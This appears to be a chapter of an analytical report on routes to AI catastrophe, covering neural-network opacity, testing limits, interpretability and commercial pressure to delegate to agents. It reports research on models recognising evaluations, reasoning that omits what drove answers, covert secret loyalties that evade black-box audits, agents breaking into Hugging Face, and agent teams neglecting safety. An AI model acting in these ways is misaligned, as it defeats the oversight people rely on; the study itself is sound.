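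In **multipolar conflict**, faster growth makes any lead a bigger advantage. If the pace doubles, a country six months ahead of its rival is ahead by what used to be a year of progress. The rival then has more to fear from waiting and less time to negotiate, which strengthens the motive for a preventive attack. This danger depends on what governments believe about the pace, so even a mistaken report of rapid progress could contribute to a war.

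Faster capability growth probably affects **misalignment** more than the other routes to catastrophe. Safety researchers may have to repeat much of their work for each generation of models, and a company can give a new model important work long before the rest of the economy adopts it. People also have less time to check each piece of that work. Fortune reported that, by OpenAI's own measure, its agents now add over three days' worth of research for each day its researchers work. A researcher who spends an hour a day checking three days' worth of agents' work has 20 minutes for each day's worth, and would have ten if the agents' output doubled.

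## The opacity of neural networks

Extra time to check an AI system's work helps only if the checks can reveal what matters. With ordinary software, they often can. If a tax program charges someone too much, a programmer can find the line of code that sets the rate and correct it. Modern AI systems are neural networks, which contain no such line because programmers don't write their behaviour line by line.

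A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. A training program feeds the network some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It does this for trillions of words, and later stages reward answers that people or other AI systems prefer. Engineers write the training program and choose the examples, but the training process sets the weights.

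Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by today's standards, has eight billion weights. Someone who read one per second would need about 250 years to read them all, and would still not know how the model behaves. A single weight doesn't hold a fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, the network's small computing units.

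Researchers who have a network's weights can record every neuron while it runs, switch some off and see what changes. But they lack a translation from this arithmetic into reasons for what the network does. On the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's researchers write of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

### Mechanism, future behaviour and conduct

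People call AI opaque for three different reasons. The first is opacity of mechanism, which means that people cannot explain how a model produces its output. The second is opacity of future behaviour, which means that they cannot predict what the model will do in untested situations. The third is opacity of conduct, which concerns the company more than the network and means that outsiders cannot see what the developer has done, such as what data it used, what its tests found and whether it kept its promises.

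Each of these can exist without the others. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved headaches long before 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane worked out how. Meteorologists understand the physics of the atmosphere but can't forecast next month's storms. Volkswagen's engineers knew how their diesel cars worked and what came out of the exhaust, but regulators and the public didn't find out until 2015, because the software ran the full pollution controls only when it detected a laboratory test.

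The two kinds of opacity also have different remedies. Explaining a network's mechanism takes scientific discoveries that can't be produced on demand, and even a fully candid company can't disclose what it doesn't know about its own model. But a company could immediately end much of the opacity about its conduct by opening its records. When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, no advance in the science of neural networks would have filled in the gaps.

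### The limits of testing

The obvious way to find out what a model will do is to test it. Suppose testers try a model in n situations drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. So 10,000 tests without a failure are good evidence that the model fails less often than 3 times in 10,000. But a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day could stay below that rate and still fail nearly 30,000 times a day.

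Random tests are likely to miss rare situations, and a single rare situation could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A situation that comes up once in ten million conversations has a 0.1% chance of appearing among 10,000 random tests. Testers therefore design difficult cases, but they can design only the ones they think of. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Nelson Elhage and colleagues as observing that the creators and users of large models routinely discover capabilities they were unaware of, even years after training.

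The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in one. But because it could, a clean result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in use, as with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

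Advanced models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives developers a second source of evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, to stop the second agent before it does harm.

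This works only to the extent that the text reflects what the model is doing. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested that in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The result is less worrying for hard tasks, where a model may need to write down its steps to succeed.

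Reading an AI system's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI concluded from its own tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The danger is greatest when a system's actions look harmless, because its reasoning is then the main clue that something is wrong. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail in such cases.

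Such text may in any case be able to cover only part of a model's processing. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude can report on and reason with a small set of its internal representations, while a much larger volume of processing runs automatically, according to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's research.

Even a full and honest record can be too long for people to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR's investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse them and still had some doubt about whether the AI had described them correctly.

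### Reading the network itself

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, without relying on tests or on the model's own account. Early researchers hoped to do this one neuron at a time, but they soon found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the mixed activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

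In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this detour was unnecessary. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even on its most generous measure. Using better tools on a modern open model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures are natural extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" during training and then "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent.

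The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata concedes, and the essay is presented as a working hypothesis. But other researchers have found similar results by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown that a description in terms of neurons can need as few active parts as one from a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

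In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more practically. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in parts of another Qwen model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

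That is impressive, but a safety monitor faces a harder task. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and a description gives the wrong answer 5% of the time whether the neuron fires or not. The description would produce about 50 false alarms for each passage on which the neuron fires. Relevant passages are also harder to tell from nearly relevant ones than from random ones.

Size is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A 200-token answer from the largest model would involve about 57 million neuron activations. The same author calculates that the Qwen model in the Goodfire study kept about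 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes a part that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share it needs to 12%.

Researchers can now say what most of the pieces in some open models do, which almost nobody expected three years ago. They still can't use this knowledge to determine whether a model is safe, because they may understand every piece and still miss a dangerous flaw in the whole. As testingthewaters points out, it is also unclear how far the results apply to the leading companies' private models, since their designs are not public.

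The largest teams have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability group had turned from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its cause.

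One tool for this is the *Jacobian lens*, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might work out "Texas" on the way to "Austin" without writing it, and the lens could show that step. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version finds such intermediate steps more reliably. These tools could partly make up for what written reasoning no longer reveals, but nobody has shown that they can replace written reasoning.

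### Knowledge that may still be there

Opacity matters for misuse when a developer wants to make a model safe to share. A model that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a pathogen. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes work with the company AE Studio on restricting such knowledge to trusted users. A more drastic option, *unlearning*, aims to delete the knowledge. But a model that fails every question about a subject may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it, and developers can't tell which from its answers alone.

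Deeb and Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They take a set of unrelated facts that should all be gone, retrain the model on some of them, and check whether it gets better at the others. Since the facts don't imply one another, improvement suggests that the others were never removed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models whose makers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to have only hidden it.

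Understanding neural networks better may also help developers delete concepts from them. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that breaks parts of a model's weights into readable features and removes those connected with a chosen concept. The method cut accuracy on the concept to as low as 7.7%, and the deletion was up to 38% more robust than with leading alternatives. It is still some way from guaranteeing complete deletion, and a company that releases a model's weights publicly can't recall them if the deletion is incomplete.

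### Hidden loyalties

A plotter might also give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it appears to serve everyone but covertly advances the interests of one person or group. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes this danger and argues that AI could let a small group seize power without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past coups needed. If governments and armed forces came to depend on such a model, whoever it secretly served could control them all at once.

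Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small test models to see whether auditors could detect this. In narrow circumstances, the models encouraged users to commit extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The encouragement appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to bring it out.

When auditors could only converse with the models and didn't know which politician to ask about, none of 3,150 responses across seven test models and five techniques revealed the loyalty, even though the auditors already knew the triggering circumstances for a third of them. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17%. The audits also produced false alarms. When automated auditors knew both the name and the circumstances, the smallest model gave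 loyal-looking responses in 70% of conversations before it was trained to be loyal.

An auditor could test every pair of possible beneficiary and circumstance and compare the results. With 200 beneficiaries, 50 circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 200,000 conversations, and the auditor's list might not include the right pair.

Inspecting the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples for concern. When one sample in eight was tainted, five of the seven samples given the highest rating were tainted. When only one in 32 was tainted, one of the three given the highest rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. They warn that a more sophisticated attacker might defeat this check, and they did not try methods that look inside the model. Shone and Dunlap found that examining neurons helps auditors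 discover hidden behaviours in retrained models.

Those methods require access to the training data or the weights. An outside auditor who has neither can only talk to the model, the approach that found nothing. In this case, the company's secrecy makes the network's opacity much harder to overcome.

A loyalty deliberately planted in a model and a misaligned goal that arose by accident pose nearly the same problem for an auditor, because both stay hidden until the right situation triggers them. A reliable way to read a model's goals would help against both. This is the clearest case of opacity contributing to both misalignment and misuse.

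### How much transparency would change

The interventionist test asks what would happen to each route if people could understand and predict AI models while everything else stayed the same.

Transparency would reduce the risk from **misalignment** the most, removing a large part of it. Training rewards what a model does, whatever goal lies behind it. A model that aims to help its users and one that aims for high ratings will act alike as long as helping earns high ratings. Tests that resemble training can't distinguish them, so the developer releases either one with the same confidence. The difference appears only when the goals conflict, for instance when a capable agent could get a better rating by concealing a mistake. If developers could read the model's goal, they could catch the problem before release. They would still have to find a way to correct it and be willing to delay the model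 while rivals moved ahead.

Much **misuse** would continue even if neural networks were transparent, because it depends on tools that do what people ask. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how researchers in 2022 altered a drug-design system to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. This did not depend on anyone misunderstanding the system's purpose. Similarly, a ruler who openly commands obedient AI systems does not need them to have a secret loyalty. Transparency would help where the danger lies in something hidden, such as a planted loyalty or knowledge that a developer wrongly believes it has deleted.

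It could also make some misuse easier. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, individual neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need special training. The same control that lets a developer make a model safer could let an abuser with a downloaded copy make it less safe. Overall, it probably reduces misuse modestly, but it might increase misuse of models that anyone can download.

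In **multipolar conflict**, a government may promise that its AI is only for defence, or that it has stopped training more powerful systems. Its rival can't confirm this, so it prepares for the worst, and the first government sees those preparations as a threat. Reading a model's goals would help verify the first promise only if the rival could examine the model, but sharing the weights would give the rival the weapon itself. Inspectors could check the second promise by watching data centres, without understanding any neural network.

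More information doesn't always reduce the danger. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, the risk of disaster was lowest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. A government that learns for certain that it is losing may be more tempted to attack than one that is unsure. Transparency about whether each side is keeping its promises could substantially lower the risk of war, but revealing who is ahead might raise it.

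Opacity contributes to **gradual erosion** by making decisions hard to contest. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan. She asks why, and the staff can give her only the system's own explanation, which may not be the real reason. Her appeal fails because nobody can identify an error. After enough cases like hers, the staff stop expecting to overrule the system, and eventually they may no longer know how to judge an application themselves.

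A true explanation would give her something to dispute, but it might not make the staff more watchful. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes how detailed explanations can overload busy users such as doctors, who then take mental shortcuts and trust the system too much. Transparency also wouldn't remove the competition that leads firms to hand over decisions to AI. A bank has one less reason to keep its loan officers if its AI is better than they are and easy to understand.

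## Commercial pressure to delegate to autonomous AI

A bank delegates authority when it lets an AI system grant or refuse loans without a loan officer approving each decision. Delegation like this makes both misaligned takeover and gradual takeover by aligned AI easier, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat them as separate risks. If the system is misaligned, it can now move money instead of only giving advice about it. If it does what the bank wants, the bank needs fewer loan officers. Those it lets go lose their wages and the power to strike, and the bank loses their skills.

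Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate to an AI system may still be able to overrule it, replace it or change the arrangement. Commercial pressure is dangerous to the extent that it erodes those abilities.

### How competition cuts human review

Suppose an insurance officer takes 20 minutes to settle a claim, so she settles 24 in an eight-hour day. If an AI system settles the claims and she spends five minutes checking each one, she gets through 96. A faster AI system wouldn't raise that number, because her checks already fill the day. She can get through more only by checking less. If she checked one claim in four, she could get through 384 a day.

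Her employer might prefer to keep all the checks, but a rival can make that expensive. Suppose two insurers, A and B, share 12,000 customers a month, each with one claim. An insurer earns $8 on a claim that a person checks and $4 on one that nobody checks, because the checks prevent mistakes that cost more than the reviewers' time. An insurer without a rival would therefore check every claim. But checks delay payment, so the insurer that checks a larger share of its claims loses customers to its faster rival, at a rate of 400 a month for every ten percentage points of difference.

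| Claims A checks | Claims B checks | A's customers | A's monthly profit | B's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 6,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| 100% | 75% | 5,000 | $40,000 | $49,000 |
| 62.5% | 75% | 6,500 | $42,250 | $38,500 |
| 50% | 50% | 6,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |

B gains by cutting its checks to 75%, because the 1,000 extra customers are worth more than the extra mistakes cost. A's best reply is to cut to 62.5%, which gives B a reason to cut again. They stop cutting at 50%, where neither can gain by changing alone. As in a race between AI developers, each has done what was best for itself and both are worse off. They don't stop checking altogether, because mistakes still cost them something.

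Returning to full checking is harder. If each insurer has dismissed half its reviewers and would have to spend $150,000 to hire and train replacements, it would take more than a year to recover that cost, and only if the other insurer also returned to full checking.

The supply of reviewers may also shrink before the AI system can replace them, because people stop training for work they expect AI to take over and firms stop paying for the training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Employers must also pay taxes and meet safety standards for human workers that mostly don't apply to AI, which gives them another reason to use AI instead.

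This may not feel like a loss at first. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. The first insurance officer to lose her job may therefore lose it to a colleague who uses AI well and has good reason to welcome the technology.

### What people still check

The most detailed public data on delegation come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent.

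That division is fairly reassuring about gradual erosion, since people still choose the goals, but less so about misalignment, because an agent can do harm through the way it carries out a harmless request. The study also gives a reason to worry about lost skills. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. But intermediate users did nearly as well as experts, so working knowledge may be enough to direct an agent.

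People delegate more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had partly switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

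The same study looked at nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, where step-by-step approval takes the most time.

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default setting so that it no longer asks most subscribers to approve individual actions. In *auto mode*, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. To test this, the company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each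 session with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Keeping them as a second check would have added little, because they caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers let it run for longer. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Still, neither point easily accounts for a gap this large. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval tire people out and don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the automated check still lets 11% through.

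So a person who approves an AI's decisions may have given up control long before anyone removes the approval step. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that only give advice. As the user stops second-guessing such a system, it gains the power to act. A test before launch might correctly find that no single answer could do much harm, but that finding would become outdated as the user's trust grew.

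Replacing a tired reviewer with a good automated check can prevent accidents, including some that a misaligned agent would cause, but it does nothing to preserve the reviewer's skills or job. It could therefore lower the risk from misalignment while raising the risk of gradual erosion. The drop in misalignment risk may not last once companies trust the check enough to give agents much more authority.

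### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Companies also delegate to teams of agents that divide up the work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following ethical rules, although every agent had received the same safety training.

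*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated the reason. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Even a program that treated 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 test cases, and no one else, would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

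A single agent running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model prioritised saving lives much more than a team on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, though. When agents built a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or of a team on a different task.

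Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the harm if they noticed it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. They explained much less on the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model.

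The agents obeyed the manager and kept to the part of the job they had been given, which is usually what an employer wants. Having them review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. All five models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may respond differently.

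These agents had a common goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person. In one of its four settings, between four and 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs on a shared computing budget too small for all of them. When one Claude Opus 5 agent served everybody, it achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30%, even though they could message each other. Agents in larger groups were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16.

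Here too, Paliskara and colleagues found remedies, but they differed by setting. When agents shared a budget, a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results. In a simulated clinic, better instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single agent that handled every patient without those instructions had a success rate of 84.3%. When agents placed group orders, blocking the purchase until the buyer's agent had read its messages worked better than putting a lead agent in charge of paying.

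Each remedy needed someone with authority over the whole arrangement. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, and a clinic can set rules for everyone who uses its calendar. But competing companies have no such authority over one another, and neither do millions of separate users.

### The economy, culture and the state

The theory of gradual disempowerment applies this problem to a whole society. Even if every AI system does what its owner asks, the combined result might be one that no person chose. Kulveit and colleagues trace the process through the economy, culture and the state, all of which have depended on people until now.

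People could stay rich while the economy grew mostly in directions that AI systems chose. In a worse case, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable.

Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers would eventually run short of people to spread it, which limited how harmful culture could become. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of the culture, such an ideology could survive without healthy followers. It might also spread too fast for people to learn to resist it the way they slowly learned to recognise spam.

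A state with automated police and armed forces would no longer depend on people who can refuse an order. A government that needs little from its citizens can ignore them, as already happens in countries that rely on oil revenue.

Fixing one system may weaken another. For example, if AI ends most paid work, a government could tax AI profits and give everyone an income. That would replace the lost wages, but citizens would then rely for money on a state that no longer depended on them.

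Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, made the most serious objection to the theory of gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that the convincing versions of the theory either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power, rather than everyone losing it. People would still own the companies even if they earned no wages, and aligned AI could invest for them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on how to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

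Kulveit replied that someone can hold formal power without real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Similarly, an AI system in a ministry might serve the ministry as an institution rather than the minister who nominally runs it. Ownership doesn't guarantee real power either, because property rights depend on the state's willingness to enforce them.

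The example of the monarchy supports only part of this reply. It shows that a title can outlive the power attached to it, but English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. Davidson asks why today's leaders, with far better advice, would not see the danger and change their AI systems' goals. Kulveit answers that large institutions already steer their leaders more than the reverse, which is plausible but hard to test.

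Davidson's case that some people would keep power is more convincing than the opposing view. Still, he accepts that citizens could lose most of their influence without anyone staging a coup. He also expects people to deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, but the example of the two insurers shows that delegation can become harder to reverse while everyone waits.

His objection also affects how to count the routes. If gradual erosion works mainly through slightly misaligned AI systems, some of its probability is already counted under misalignment. The two routes would then be correlated partly because the categories overlap, not only because delegation drives both.

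### Delegation in war

Armed forces are under similar pressure to let AI systems act quickly. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

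Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

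The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't establish what Maven showed the people who approved the strike or how carefully they checked it. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long each review took, because many officers may have worked at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before. Old intelligence could also have led to the same strike without any AI. Amodei's point about the final decision would settle little even if everyone accepted it, because a person can approve a target without properly examining it.

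Minab is therefore weak evidence that delegation makes war more likely. At most, it suggests that in a war already under way, AI can increase the number of strikes faster than people can check them. The link to multipolar conflict also requires a mistake of this kind to start or escalate a war before anyone can correct it.

An incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 gives some reason to take that step seriously. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recounts how the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain into waiting for orders. A system built for speed would not allow for such an argument. But it might also have avoided the two officers' mistake, since they were exhausted, overheated and out of radio contact.

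*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could shrink in steps too small to notice until commanders have given it up. The paper acknowledges that researchers lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. The effect of delegation on conflict is plausible but so far has much less support than its effects on misalignment and erosion.

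### Pressure in the other direction

Liability is the most direct reason for companies not to delegate. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. In the example of the two insurers, a law that added $2 to the cost of each unchecked claim would be enough to make both insurers check every claim again. An insurer that cut its checks to 75% while its rival checked everything would then earn $45,500 a month instead of $48,000.

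But liability works only where a victim can notice the harm and trace it to a company. It covers a wrongly refused claim much better than the gradual loss of people who know how to assess claims. It may also encourage companies to keep a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame. Such a reviewer might add little, judging by the testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Customers can also resist delegation to AI. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive told Bloomberg that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people again. It could reverse course because experienced workers were still available and customers could tell that service had got worse.

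*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out such resistance. In their account, each feedback loop worsens the loss of control, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have often fought over new technologies and changed how they were used. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as the natural result of present trends. But some of the main tools of resistance weaken as AI replaces people. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so opposition is likely to be most effective before dependence on AI sets in.

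Some developers are also trying to build restraint into their models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, describes the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

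Commercial pressure pushes companies towards the opposite ranking, because customers can easily see that an agent has failed to finish a job but may never learn that it broke a rule to succeed. If Microsoft's models stop more often than its rivals' do, the company will face the same choice as the insurer whose competitor checks fewer claims.

Even if every developer adopted the code, it would protect against misalignment much better than against gradual erosion. A hospital whose AI system always accepts shutdown can stop it at any moment, but if the hospital no longer has enough staff to treat patients without the system, stopping it would leave some of them untreated.

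## Weak institutions

Microsoft wrote its draft code for its own models and can change it at any time. An institution, such as an independent board, a regulator or a treaty body, is usually needed to hold a company to a rule that has become inconvenient.

An institution is weak if it lacks something it needs to do its job. A food inspector, for example, has to get into the kitchen (information), recognise a dangerous fridge (expertise), have the power to close the restaurant (authority), and arrive before customers fall ill (speed). She also shouldn't depend on the owner for her salary (independence). One of these can rarely make up for another. An inspector who sees every hazard still can't prevent food poisoning if she has no power to close the restaurant.

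### The function each route needs most

To prevent **misalignment**, someone has to test a model before anyone relies on it and be able to stop it if it fails. Testing just before public release is too late, because AI companies use new models internally first. The testers need expertise above all, since a model may pass only because it recognised the test.

To prevent **misuse**, the most important thing institutions do is control access. A company can turn away a suspicious customer, but it can't recall a model once it has published the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Institutions mainly lack authority here. According to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, a series of court rulings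 has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

Crisis communication matters most for **multipolar conflict**. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. If AI cuts the time for military decisions to minutes, a fast channel becomes more valuable, but officials on each side will also need to understand their own AI systems well enough to say whether an alarming move was deliberate.

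To stop **gradual erosion**, institutions need the power to reverse automation. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellites did the job better, then brought the subject back in 2015, partly because it feared an enemy could disrupt the satellites. A navy can do this because it commands its officers. Nobody has similar authority over thousands of competing firms, and a regulator that looks for unsafe products may not count the loss of skilled staff as a harm.

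Different bodies perform these four functions, so weak institutions are a shared cause only when a single problem impairs several of the functions at once. Examples include a deadlocked legislature, a shortage of officials who understand AI, and distrust between the US and China.

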